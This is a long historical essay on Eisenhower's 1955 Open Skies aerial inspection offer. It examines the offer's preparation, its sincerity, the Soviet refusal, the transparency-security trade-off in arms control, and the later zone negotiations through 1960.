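Rockefeller was waiting in Paris in case Eisenhower wanted him in Geneva. There he discussed the idea with Stassen; Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Anderson; and General Alfred Gruenther, NATO's supreme commander in Europe. They all supported it and recommended it to Eisenhower by telegram on 19 July. Radford supported the offer even though it would have let Soviet aircraft photograph every bomber base in the United States. Either he thought pictures of Soviet bases were worth that exposure, or he did not expect the Soviet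 flights to happen.

On 20 July the men in Paris came to Geneva, and that evening met Eisenhower and the advisers already there. Dulles was the last of the senior advisers to agree. In Boulden's account, the prospect of "drama and substance" with no risk to the United States persuaded him. The others were already in favour, so the meeting decided quickly. Eisenhower made the offer the next afternoon.

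They also agreed to keep it from the British, the French and the rest of the American delegation, though they could hint that a statement might be coming. The State Department's historians appear to take this from the log of C. D. Jackson, who had earlier advised Eisenhower on psychological warfare. The British may already have had their hint, since Prime Minister Anthony Eden had breakfast with Eisenhower and Dulles that morning. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* (1955) records the meeting, and Marc Trachtenberg lists what seems to be the same one among his sources on the offer.

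Secrecy made the offer more dramatic, but Eisenhower also had a bargaining reason for it. When Stassen reported in May, Eisenhower worried that if the Russians learned what Washington was considering, they would treat it as a minimum and press for further concessions. But secrecy also made it almost impossible to include allied territory in the offer that week. The Americans could hardly open their bases in allied countries to Soviet photography without asking the governments concerned, and they had chosen not to ask. Secrecy was probably not the only reason the offer left allied territory out, since Stassen already wanted a first phase limited to the two superpowers.

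### What Eisenhower specified and what he left out

The leaders met at 3.35 p.m. on 21 July, with Bulganin in the chair. Eisenhower spoke on disarmament partly from a text, which he called "this little paper", and partly off the cuff. Most of the speech was a general case for inspection. He admitted that the Americans had found no inspection method that could make certain that nuclear weapons had been eliminated, and no way to check what a government really spent on arms. Then he addressed the Soviet delegates and made his offer, which takes up only two sentences of the official text.

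The blueprints would cover each country's whole territory, each side would have "ample facilities" to take all the pictures it chose, and the exchange would begin immediately.

This was a sweeping offer, since Eisenhower excluded no area and set no cap on the photography. It was also a bare one. A Soviet official who wanted to take it up would have had to come back with questions such as these:

- How many flights could each side make, how long could they last, and how much notice would it have to give?
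- Did "facilities" mean airfields for visiting aircraft, or would the host country supply the aircraft and crews?
- What cameras could the aircraft carry, and how low could they fly?
- Did a complete blueprint include the design of nuclear weapons?
- Could Soviet aircraft photograph American bases in Europe and Asia?
- Would other countries take part, such as Britain, whose prime minister told the same meeting that it had an atomic bomb and was making a hydrogen bomb?
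- What would happen if the photographs showed a base that was missing from the blueprints?

The official text differs slightly from what Eisenhower said, but it is no more detailed. He may have meant to leave the specifics to technical talks, which would have been normal enough at a summit.

The end of the speech supports that reading. Eisenhower offered to start the exchange immediately, but then asked the conference for something much smaller. He wanted the leaders to instruct their representatives on the UN's disarmament subcommittee to give priority to studying inspection, and he suggested that the study might include testing methods step by step. The request for a study fits awkwardly with the offer to start immediately. A government with a finished scheme could have presented it that afternoon, or at least promised it for the following week.

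At the same meeting, Eden proposed a smaller plan that was a little more concrete about who would appoint the inspectors and roughly where they would go. The military commanders would appoint teams to supervise the forces on both sides of the line dividing Europe, within an area whose depth was still to be agreed.

### Was it sincere?

A plan with little detail is as consistent with a sincere offer settled the night before as with propaganda, so other evidence is needed to tell which it was.

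Some of the evidence points to propaganda. The panel had designed its proposals partly as a test that Moscow might fail, and Rockefeller had presented his advice to the president as psychological strategy. Dulles liked the drama of the offer. Eisenhower said in the speech that he had been searching for words that could convince everyone of American sincerity, which suggests he was thinking hard about the audience.

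Marc Trachtenberg quotes Eisenhower as saying that the point was to propose something "that we can do in our own advantage". The remark is hard to date because Trachtenberg cites several records together. He dates one of them 20 July 1957, but its page number places it among the papers from 20 July 1955 in the volume on that year's summit. The 1957 date is almost certainly a slip, and the record is probably that of the evening meeting at which Eisenhower and his advisers settled the offer. If so, Trachtenberg has at least some evidence from before the Soviet refusal that the Americans saw the offer as lopsided or likely to fail, which strengthens his case on motive. Hall also reports Eisenhower saying that he had known the Soviets would not accept, but Eisenhower said this after the refusal.

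The best evidence that the offer was sincere comes from a meeting in Washington on 28 July, a week after the speech. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) is a top-secret record of that meeting, where the participants had no public to impress. Dulles told them that the proposal was dramatic but also a serious way to start a disarmament programme. He urged them not to follow it up "as if it were a propaganda stunt". He wanted to send Moscow a note with further details and, if the Soviets did not accept, to avoid berating them for at least a month.

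Stassen interrupted to say that his task force was already developing the plan and drafting a note. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson called the plan a practical beginning of inspection. Eisenhower suggested that they keep pressing it, even if they had to accept some Soviet ideas about inspection in return. After the speech, he had told Khrushchev in person that he would take the Soviet inspection plan if Moscow took his.

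The Americans assigned people to write the details of the plan after Khrushchev had already dismissed the idea. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* (1955) describes his reaction as "100 percent negative". The Americans therefore seem to have wanted more than a refusal. If propaganda had been their whole purpose, his reaction would have been enough, and they could have started to exploit it that week.

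Dulles's advice may have been meant to serve propaganda, but the secret discussion of how many aircraft the plan needed suggests that the offer was more than that. A proposal makes better propaganda if people believe it is serious, and waiting a month before criticizing Moscow would make the criticism more convincing. Dulles also told the council that Geneva had put the Soviet Union on the defensive, which he counted as a gain, but he was talking about the conference as a whole.

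Eisenhower also told the council that the Americans had wanted the final document from Geneva to include a special instruction to the UN to concentrate on inspection. He had asked for this at the end of his speech, and it was the speech's only formal request. Two days later, the Soviets objected and the Americans gave it up in order to get wording that linked German reunification to European security. The Americans may well have been sincere about inspection, but they cared more about Germany. The choice was in character, since the Quantico panel had named German reunification and a serious disarmament agreement as the two most important American objectives.

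On balance, the records from that July support McDonnell's reading that the offer was real and also promised a public advantage. They contain no sign that Eisenhower would have backed out if Bulganin had accepted.

### How much was ready

If Bulganin had said yes on 22 July, the Americans would have had no agreed position on most of the questions listed above. They had a principle, a clear purpose, a president committed to both, and an aircraft within weeks of its first flight. They also had Stassen's volumes on inspection, which included rules for reporting military movements.

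The discussion on 28 July shows that planning was still at an early stage. Senator William Knowland, the Republican leader, worried that hundreds of Soviet aircraft might fly over the United States on "peaceful" missions and all drop nuclear bombs at once. Dulles answered that the number of aircraft "might be relatively few". Even in private, a week after the president had announced the plan to the world, he had no figure to give. Stassen felt he had to add that the plan did not involve exchanging nuclear weapon designs. Eisenhower replied that of course it did not, but his speech had left the point open.

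The offer was therefore not yet a prepared proposal, if that means a verification scheme that experts have worked out before the other side is willing to negotiate it. Its general principles had received about two months of serious thought and its operating rules very little. But by 30 August Stassen's staff had turned two sentences into an outline plan for the UN. This suggests either that they had more material on file than Eisenhower used, or that an outline doesn't take long to write once it is needed.

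The order of events matters for the preparation view. The panel deserves credit for giving Eisenhower an idea he could announce. But anyone who searched the speech for a design in 1989 would have found only that idea and the principle of reciprocity. If later negotiators inherited anything more useful from the 1950s, it probably came from Stassen's staff or from work officials did after Moscow began to refuse.

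## Why the Soviet Union refused, and whether a different design could have helped

Soviet leaders objected that the flights would mainly serve intelligence services, would not reduce arms and would not cover American bases abroad. At least once, they also hinted that the offer was propaganda. The United States could have met some of these objections by changing the offer. The objection about intelligence was the hardest to meet, because photographs that can warn of an attack can also help someone plan one.

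### From Geneva to Bulganin's letter

On 20 July, the day before he proposed Open Skies, Eisenhower had lunch with Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and a wartime ally. Eisenhower said that either country could hide 500 atomic bombs from inspectors, but not its airfields, long-range bombers or missile factories. He asked whether inspecting such things would be politically possible in the Soviet Union, but did not mention doing it from the air. McDonnell reports that Zhukov thought inspection "entirely possible" and agreed in principle.

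When Eisenhower made his offer the next afternoon, Bulganin, who was chairing, said the Soviet Union would study it. Khrushchev turned it down at the buffet soon afterwards. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, was with them. According to his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955), Khrushchev said that the flights would only let both intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. He argued that the right way to ease tension was to reduce arms, and that Eisenhower's plan would leave them as they were or even let them grow.

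Zhukov then joined the group and sided with Khrushchev. Eisenhower told Zhukov that during the war he would surely have given many roubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower meant to show how useful photographs could be, but his example also explains why a general might not want the other side to have them.

In Bohlen's note, Khrushchev is polite, says he is convinced that Eisenhower is sincere, and complains that the intelligence services of both countries would benefit. Secretary of State Dulles reported much the same in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, writing that the Soviet leaders saw the flights as an extension of existing intelligence work and no substitute for banning atomic weapons and reducing arms. In later, harsher accounts, Khrushchev denounces the offer as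 an "espionage plot".

Eisenhower told it differently a week later. In the State Department's record of the National Security Council meeting on 28 July, he says that Khrushchev called the offer impractical and mainly a propaganda move. Neither Bohlen nor Dulles had reported that charge. Eisenhower may have combined two conversations, because he also described an exchange on 22 July in which Khrushchev remarked that people at conferences always made proposals they knew others would reject, just to gain a propaganda advantage. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev answered that he had not meant the president.

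Eisenhower concluded that the Soviet delegates disagreed among themselves and that some took the offer seriously. He may have been right, but Bulganin may only have been polite when he promised to study the proposal. According to McDonnell, Bulganin officially refused on 4 August in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament.

The outline plan that the Americans gave the UN in late August, as summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Sparring on Arms* (1955), settled several matters that Eisenhower had left open:

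- Each country would inspect with its own aircraft and equipment, carrying people from the inspected country on board.
- It would have the use of airfields there, and of communications for reporting home quickly.
- The blueprints would list all military plants and installations, and the strength, command structure and location of the main forces.
- Observers on the ground and at sea would check the blueprints, as well as aircraft.
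- The exchange would go in stages, starting with the least sensitive information that could still guard against surprise attack.

In his letter of 19 September, made public four days later, Bulganin wrote that "in principle, we have no objections to this proposal", but that photography and exchanges of information would matter only once the two sides had agreed to reduce arms and take steps towards banning atomic weapons. He also complained that the plan ignored forces stationed outside the two countries.

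The Federation thought that Moscow had "carefully avoided rejection", whereas McDonnell counts the letter as another refusal. McDonnell's reading is more accurate, because Bulganin would not allow the flights until there was a disarmament agreement, and none was close. But Bulganin's wording allowed Washington to keep asking. Eisenhower (1955), in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, replied on 11 October that he was encouraged by such full consideration, and that he would answer Bulganin's questions when his doctors let him do more. In a later letter, Eisenhower bluntly told Bulganin that he had rejected the proposal.

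### The Soviet plan of 10 May

By Eisenhower's account, Khrushchev also made a counter-offer at the buffet. He asked the president to accept the inspection plan that the Soviet Union had put to the UN's disarmament subcommittee on 10 May.

When the Soviet government presented that plan, it admitted that a country could make nuclear weapons without inspectors finding out. Eisenhower had come to the same conclusion. Inspectors who cannot find the bombs can still watch for the forces that would accompany an attack. The Soviet plan would have placed inspectors at control posts in large ports, at railway junctions, on main roads and at airfields. It also called for an early halt to nuclear tests, but included no means of checking that countries had stopped.

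An army preparing to invade has to move large numbers of men and vehicles by road and rail, and inspectors posted at the junctions would notice. Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the posts were meant to reveal any forward movement of forces. Eisenhower inferred that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare, an understandable concern given that Germany had invaded their country 14 years earlier. The posts would have been less useful against the attack that worried Washington, a bomber strike, because inspectors would see the preparations only if they were stationed at the right airfield. But fixed posts had an advantage for Moscow, which could keep its secrets away from them.

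Khrushchev had no answer to Eisenhower's offer to accept both plans and, in Eisenhower's words, "ran out". The offer was less generous than it sounds. Khrushchev wanted inspection posts instead of flights, and the two together would have shown the Americans more than the flights alone. Eisenhower was also offering to accept a plan he considered impractical because it needed so many inspectors. He repeated the offer in October, and Moscow again declined.

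### Objections that Washington could have answered

Bulganin was right to object that the plan left out American bases abroad. The flights were supposed to make surprise attack harder, but American bombers could take off from allied countries, which Soviet aircraft would have had no right to photograph. He also asked whether the allied governments would permit such photography, and the American government had no answer ready. Stassen said only that the agreement should cover each country from one end to the other.

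Moscow did not accept even when the United States extended its offer to those bases in October. The American notes from July contain nothing about bases, so the bases were probably not the original reason for the refusal. Still, Washington could have removed this objection at the start by consulting its allies first.

A private approach would have weakened the suspicion of propaganda, and Eisenhower had the opportunity over lunch with Zhukov. McDonnell suspects that he deliberately avoided mentioning aircraft so that the Soviets might publicly reject something they had favoured. Eisenhower never explained himself, so this is a guess, but McDonnell's advice to avoid negotiating in public is sensible either way. If Eisenhower had raised the flights privately, he could have heard the objections before a refusal became a matter of prestige, although the aircraft would still have photographed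 the same things.

Khrushchev was also right that the plan did not reduce arms. Eisenhower answered that the flights would ease tension and that reductions would follow, but American policy was the obstacle, because Washington did not want the reductions Moscow was asking for. At the meeting on 28 July, Dulles was pleased that the delegation had kept a ban on the bomb out of the Geneva document without the public noticing. He said there was now time to prepare public opinion for American opposition to such a ban. In the following weeks Donald Quarles, the Air Force secretary, told foreign air attachés that American security would rest on keeping overwhelming nuclear air power, according to press reports collected by the Federation of American Scientists.

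Khrushchev therefore had good reason to doubt that reductions would follow. Washington could have attached a limit on arms to the flights, and Stassen already had a scheme for holding bombers and missiles at a stable level. Such a limit would have given Moscow something in return for opening its territory. But it might also have preserved the American lead, so the Soviets could well have refused it too.

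The two governments also disagreed about sequence. Eisenhower wanted to inspect Soviet forces before relying on any reductions, but the Soviets wanted reductions first. When the Soviet Union announced a cut in military manpower in 1956, Eisenhower (1956) welcomed it in another *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* but doubted that such cuts would do much to remove fear.

### The transparency-security trade-off

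Many Americans recognized that the intelligence objection was strong. One newspaper correspondent quoted by the Federation compared the offer to asking the Soviets for "a perfect map of bomber targets". Another newspaper doubted that Washington would let Soviet officers look over General LeMay's shoulder. Eisenhower told the British at breakfast on 20 July that he did not think the United States would lose anything, since the Russians already knew where its installations were.

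In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat this as a general problem, the transparency-security trade-off. Information that proves a state is keeping an agreement can also help an opponent attack it or compete with it. In their model, state A wants to know whether state B is secretly arming. B can either open itself to inspection or stay closed, which leaves A with only its own spies and sensors.

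The first condition for a deal is that B must not want to cheat in secret:

δ [λ + τ(1 − λ)] S ≥ δλG − k

- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt to arm.
- λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in any one period.
- S is what the two sides together gain from having a deal.
- G is how much better off B would be with the new arms than if A caught and punished it.
- k is the cost of an attempt.
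- δ is the weight that states give to the next period compared with this one.

The left side is the reward that B risks losing if it cheats, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better inspection raises τ and makes cheating less attractive. The lowest value of τ that deters B is the transparency requirement, or τ-min.

The second condition, the security requirement, is that A must not want to abuse what it learns. The more A sees, the better it may do in a war or an arms race. Above some level, τ-max, A would do better to exploit its knowledge than to keep the deal, so B will not open up that far. A deal with inspections is possible only if τ-min is no higher than τ-max. Otherwise, every inspection is either too weak for A or too dangerous for B.

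Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that fear of cheating is not enough to explain why arms control fails. If inspection revealed only whether B was arming, B could safely accept as much inspection as A needed, so a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They also show that a state may refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to cheating. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because their visits could help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

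The model is about limits on arms, and Open Skies set none, so the model fits 1955 only if "arming" stands for preparing a surprise attack. It still makes Khrushchev's complaint about arms look stronger, because most of S comes from the cost of arming or fighting that a deal avoids. Open Skies would have saved nothing directly on weapons, so Moscow was asked to expose its bases in return for reassurance alone.

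### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A weak state has 20 bombers in four groups, which it hides at four of its 40 airfields. A strong state can destroy any 20 airfields in a surprise attack. The strong state wants to be sure that the weak state is not preparing to attack, and the weak state wants at least one group of bombers to survive so that it can retaliate.

Without photographs, the strong state has to pick 20 airfields at random. Its chance of hitting all four groups is about 5 percent (20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37), which is a poor basis for starting a war.

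Now suppose the strong state may photograph some of the airfields, chosen at random. It will notice preparations for an attack if its pictures include at least one of the four groups. But it will also learn where that group is and which of the photographed airfields are empty. The table assumes the bombers do not move after the pictures are taken.

| Airfields photographed | Chance of noticing preparations | Chance of destroying every bomber |
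|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 43% | 12% |
| 8 | 61% | 20% |
| 10 | 70% | 26% |
| 17 | 90% | 61% |
| 20 | 95% | 85% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

If the strong state insists on a 90 percent chance of noticing preparations, it needs to photograph at least 17 airfields. If the weak state will not accept more than a 20 percent chance of losing every bomber, it can allow no more than eight. No number suits both, however long they negotiate. Letting the weak state photograph the strong one in return does not help much if the weak state has already bought maps of the strong one.

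Inspecting something else might help. Suppose that the weak state's bombers can reach the strong state only by refuelling at four northern bases, which are normally empty. Observers at those bases would notice any preparations for an attack, and the strong state would still have only a 5 percent chance of destroying every bomber. Both states would be better off than with no inspection, because the strong state would have warning of an attack and less reason to strike first out of fear.

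This solution fails if the weak state acquires bombers that can fly the whole way from their home airfields. Preparations would then be visible only at the places the strong state would want to bomb, and the two states would be back to bargaining over the table. A change in military strength could solve this problem. If the strong state could destroy only three airfields, it could photograph all 40 and one group would still survive.

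Photographs also show how few bombers a country has, which can matter as much as where they are. Coe and Vaynman give a British example from the early 1930s. The Admiralty opposed inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the government feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. Moving aircraft around does not hide a shortage. Flights over the whole country would have exposed a shortage of bombers, while observers at the northern bases would not.

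### Could a less revealing inspection have worked in 1955?

A less revealing inspection helped produce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections at missile facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that such inspections would put their own secrets at too much risk as well. In the second round of talks, the United States asked for access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

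Better design only partly explains that success. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, not to protect military power. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheavals such as a change of leader can make arms control possible, but a new leader was evidently not enough in 1955, two years after Stalin's death.

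The northern bases in the example resemble the forward bases that the CIA expected the Soviet Union to use in a large attack. The two countries could have agreed to watch only such bases, including the American ones abroad, which would also have addressed Bulganin's complaint. Moscow itself proposed limited aerial zones in 1956 and 1957, so it was not opposed to aerial photography altogether.

But the strong state in the example knows there are exactly four northern bases. The Americans in 1955 had no such certainty, so they could not have trusted a list that Moscow drew up. To check the list, they would have had to search the rest of the country, which was what the Soviets wanted to prevent.

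A third party might have searched both countries and told each side only whether the other was preparing an attack. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle, but both sides have to trust the inspectors to be impartial and to keep what they see secret. A suspicious government would expect spies among the inspectors, and the CIA reportedly did penetrate the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

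A better offer in 1955 could have included American bases abroad, been made privately, and started with flights over forward bases or a small zone. Moscow would have had fewer easy objections, and a negotiation might have started. But the Soviet Union probably still would not have agreed to flights over its whole territory. Washington wanted those flights because it knew so little about the Soviet interior, and the Soviet Union, as the weaker side, had strong reason to preserve that secrecy.

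### What Soviet records have and have not shown

This judgement rests mostly on American evidence. McDonnell's account of the refusal relies on American notes of conversations and on Soviet speeches and letters meant for the public. Coe and Vaynman write in their online appendix that internal Soviet discussions are "not readily available". They have memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings for the missile treaty of 1987, but nothing comparable for 1955.

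Coe and Vaynman's best Soviet evidence is a disarmament proposal that Moscow submitted to the UN in 1959. Its drafters described a contradiction between the need to admit foreign inspectors to military sites and the fear that others would use the information against the country's security. This is almost exactly the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, but the proposal was a public document and came four years after Geneva. Also in 1959, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had no important military secrets to protect. They reasonably infer that it did not oppose inspection on principle.

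A top-secret American paper of 1963 said that the Soviets mainly worried that access to their territory would reveal targets and make it easier to destroy their forces in a first strike. It added that the leadership also had a fundamental objection to any rival authority on Soviet soil. These were American inferences. In 1955, an offer that left most Soviet airfields out of view could have helped if Khrushchev was afraid for them, but no choice of bases or cameras would have changed his mind if he could not tolerate foreign inspectors answering to someone else. Records of what Soviet leaders said to one another between the buffet on 21 July and the speech on 4 August might show which it was.

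## What happened to the idea between 1955 and 1989

Washington and Moscow kept bargaining over aerial photography for nearly five years after Geneva, and in 1957 the Soviet Union offered to open about a third of its territory to American cameras. From 1960 until 1989, neither government proposed mutual flights over their two countries. But during those years the United States photographed the Soviet Union without permission, and other agreements gave both countries practice in inspection.

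### Working out the flights

On 30 August 1955 the Americans gave the UN an outline plan that divided the work into disclosure, inspection and evaluation. George Whitmore, then chief topographic engineer of the US Geological Survey, described the plan to fellow specialists in March 1958 in *The Role of Photogrammetry in an "Open Skies" Program*. After the exchange of blueprints and the first flights, analysts would search the photographs and ground reports for signs of attack. A government planning a surprise attack would have to simultaneously falsify its blueprints, hide its forces from aircraft and fool the ground observers.

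Stassen also set up eight task forces to design a complete inspection system. General James Doolittle ran the task force on aerial inspection, which studied which sites to inspect, how to fit the flights into ordinary air traffic, what legal problems the flights raised, and how many people they would need. Eisenhower's speech had settled none of this, so most of the detailed preparation for Open Skies came after Moscow had refused it.

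Whitmore calculated how much ground the flights could photograph with equipment already in use. An Air Force jet had just photographed a strip of the United States from Los Angeles to New York and back in under seven hours. From nine miles up, a standard mapping camera covered a strip 13.5 miles wide. One aircraft could therefore photograph about 65,000 square miles in a day, or 50,000 after subtracting the overlap between strips. At that rate, photographing the whole Soviet Union, about 8.5 million square miles, would take 170 aircraft-days in good weather.

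That was enough for a survey but not for a warning system. To photograph the whole country every week, the Americans would have needed about 24 aircraft flying every day under clear skies. The pictures would also have been coarse. At Whitmore's scale of 1:94,000, a bomber with a wingspan of 50 metres would have been about half a millimetre wide on the film. He therefore proposed using broad coverage to find suspicious places, then examining them in close-up pictures at 1:10,000 or better.

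Whitmore mocked the popular belief that analysts could enlarge a picture of Manhattan until they saw people drinking tea on a patio, and he was right about mapping cameras. But the U-2 carried cameras with far longer lenses, and by then the CIA had been studying its pictures of the Soviet Union for more than a year and a half. The best evidence of what agreed flights could do was secret, so nobody could use it to argue for them in public.

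### Bargaining over zones

In March 1956 the Americans suggested a trial in which each country would open to inspection a strip 300 miles long and 100 miles wide, about the area of Scotland. The Soviet Union refused, although a strip that small need not have exposed much. Either Soviet leaders feared that a trial would lead to something larger, or they had objections beyond how much the Americans would see.

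The Soviet government made its own offer on 17 November 1956, two weeks after its tanks crushed the uprising in Hungary. It proposed aerial photography up to 500 miles on either side of the East-West line in Europe, according to *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The zone covered West Germany, the Low Countries and most of France in the west, and ended close to the Soviet border in the east. American aircraft could have photographed Soviet troops in Germany and Poland, but almost none of the bomber bases that worried Washington.

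Moscow does not seem to have expected much from the offer. In March 1957 it sent Beijing a memorandum about the disarmament talks that had just opened in London (Soviet Government 1957). Moscow told Beijing that its delegates would repeat the offer but would have instructions to oppose turning the discussion to supervision, "something the Western countries have all along desired." This is one of the few private Soviet statements available on the subject. It may play down a concession the Chinese would not have liked, but it suggests Moscow still saw inspection as the West's concern.

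Five weeks later the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, made a much larger offer. The Soviet Union would open Siberia east of 108 degrees, along with Kamchatka and Sakhalin, in return for access to Alaska and the western United States. Papers Past's *Russian Plan* gives the areas as 2.78 million square miles of Soviet territory and 2.73 million of American, which came to about a third of the Soviet Union and three-quarters of the United States. A Reuters correspondent pointed out that the Americans would expose the aircraft and missile factories of California and the test range in Nevada, while officials in Washington believed that much of Kamchatka was wasteland.

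Stassen, who led the American delegation, still thought there was room to negotiate. He told the National Security Council (1957) on 23 May that the Soviets had dropped their usual propaganda for some "plain talking". He said they feared that an incident in Europe would draw in the United States and lead to a nuclear war that would devastate their country. He also said they understood that Americans feared a surprise attack, and were willing to ease that fear if Washington would ease theirs.

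The two sides had come fairly close on Europe. The Americans had informally suggested a zone between 5 and 30 degrees east, from just east of Paris to just west of Leningrad. The Soviets replied with 0 to 25 degrees, which moved the zone about 210 miles west and removed most of the Soviet territory from it. But Stassen was pleased that the Soviets had stopped measuring from the border between the two Germanys, because the United States would never agree to treat that border as a dividing line.

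Washington was less flexible about its own territory. Stassen told the council that the United States should not open its heartland until the Soviets had opened theirs, which would probably happen only in the last stages of disarmament. In June the *Department of State Position Paper* told the delegation to accept a limited Arctic zone if Moscow refused to open everything. It barred the delegation from offering more American land in exchange for more Soviet land without a new government decision, and left decisions about any zone in Western Europe to the countries there.

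The allies then had to agree among themselves on which zones to propose. Britain and France favoured a European zone between 5 and 35 degrees east. The United States and Canada were ready to present an Arctic zone separately, but the French government strongly opposed presenting either zone without the other, according to a telegram of July 1957 in the CIA's files. At the end of July the four Western powers decided not to put the European zone forward.

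Under their joint proposal of 29 August, Moscow could either open all of the Soviet Union in exchange for all of the United States and Canada, or accept an Arctic zone. The zone covered everything north of the Arctic Circle in the Soviet Union, Canada, Alaska, Greenland and Norway, plus the rest of Alaska, Kamchatka, the far north-east of Siberia, and the Aleutian and Kurile Islands. If Moscow chose either option, the West would also open Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, or discuss a smaller zone there.

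The Arctic zone resembled the inspection of forward bases that might have suited both sides in 1955. When Dulles had outlined much the same choice in London on 2 August, Zorin had asked why anyone would inspect the Arctic, "where there was not a living soul", according to *West's Plan on Arms* (Papers Past). In fact, more than 200,000 people lived in Murmansk, and the CIA thought Soviet bombers would set out from bases in the far north. Zorin had a stronger objection, reported by TIME, that the plan left out American bases in Asia and Africa. The American share of the zone was also small. It consisted of Alaska, which at about 586,000 square miles was roughly a fifth of what Moscow had asked for in April.

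The West had also made the zones part of a larger package, which included smaller armies, an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons and a pause in testing. Under the final clause, the provisions were "inseparable", so Moscow could not accept the Arctic flights without accepting everything else. Zorin rejected the plan at once, and Western officials told reporters they were surprised he had not consulted his government, according to Papers Past's *Apparent Deadlock At London Talks*.

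American officials privately understood why he refused. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviets wanted a first agreement but saw this one as heavily weighted towards the West. He advised against treating their refusal as a fair test of their sincerity. Stassen quoted him in a report that James Lay (1957) circulated that December in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. Another copy of the report, in Lay's (1957) *U. S. Policy on Control of Armaments*, includes an intelligence estimate that Moscow saw the proposals as "heavily loaded in favor of the West."

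Stassen wanted to break up the package and offer a fairer exchange. His new northern zone would have covered all of Siberia east of 108 degrees and the Soviet Arctic, including Murmansk. In return, the West would open its own Arctic territory and enough of western Canada and the north-western United States to make the areas equal. He also suggested a European zone from 3 to 28 degrees east, a compromise between the two earlier offers.

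The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to the zones. Dulles said he might support Stassen's ideas if only technical and military considerations mattered, but for political reasons the United States should stand by its August proposals for now. He thought it should not give in to the Soviets under the conditions of the time. Stassen left the government in February 1958, and the United States did not make his offer. There is therefore no way to know whether the Soviets would have accepted a fairer design, though they might well have refused it.

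| Date | Proposed by | Area to be open | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | United States | A strip of 300 by 100 miles in each country | The Soviet Union refused |
| November 1956 | Soviet Union | 500 miles on each side of the East-West line in Europe | It used a dividing line that Washington rejected and covered few Soviet bases |
| April 1957 | Soviet Union | 2.78 million square miles of Soviet Asia for 2.73 million of the United States; Europe from 0 to 25 degrees east | Washington would not open its heartland first |
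| August 1957 | Four Western powers | All of North America north of Mexico and all of the Soviet Union, or the Arctic zone; Europe as well on either choice | The package was inseparable and favoured the West |
| April and May 1958 | United States | The Arctic zone | Soviet veto |
| May 1960 | United States | Every country willing to accept UN flights | The Paris summit collapsed |

### The Arctic veto and the last offer

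In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council that nuclear-armed American bombers were flying towards its borders. The United States answered by proposing the Arctic zone without the rest of the package. The UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) records that on 2 May ten members voted for the proposal and only the Soviet Union voted against, vetoing it.

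The American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, argued that inspection would have addressed the very danger the Soviets were complaining about. The Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, said the Americans had known how the vote would go and had held it for propaganda. Both had a point. Inspectors could have helped each side tell a training flight from an attack, but Moscow wanted the bomber flights stopped, and they would have continued under inspection.

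Three months later, in August, the government's own Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) reported that inspection zones, which the United States had just proposed, had "very limited value for warning against massive surprise attack". It said they might help against a local attack, or build confidence and give inspectors some practice. Kistiakowsky chaired the group, which included General LeMay and Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 programme.

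Missiles were the main reason for the change. Inspectors might notice crews preparing hundreds of bombers, but a missile needed less preparation and arrived much sooner. The group thought even unlimited inspection would not be decisive unless the two sides also limited their forces or kept them less ready. The United States also had to make its own bombers and missiles harder to destroy. The point about limits was close to Khrushchev's complaint in 1955 that photographs without reductions did not solve the problem.

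After three years of American work on the subject, the same experts still thought that even if talks opened that October, agreed inspections could not begin until late 1960, two years later. The conference on surprise attack did open that autumn, but it broke up because the Soviets would not discuss inspection separately from disarmament, as the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III* explains.

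Eisenhower's plan for the 1960 Paris summit avoided some of the earlier problems. The United Nations would fly over "all nations prepared to accept such inspection" (Eisenhower, 1960, *Statement by the President Concerning the Position Taken by Chairman Khrushchev*). He no longer needed to find zones of equal value, and the United States would not do the inspecting. He was prepared to propose that the United States supply part of the aircraft and equipment, which might have revived Soviet suspicions. But Khrushchev wrecked the summit over the U-2 before anyone could discuss the plan.

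### Watching without consent

The U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. According to Astronautics Now, the first flights showed that the Soviet Union did not have the large force of long-range bombers that Americans feared. Pilots made about two dozen flights over the country in four years. Eisenhower had to approve each one, and the Soviets followed them on radar and protested. After the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960, Eisenhower stopped the flights, although he told Americans that their success had been "nothing short of remarkable."

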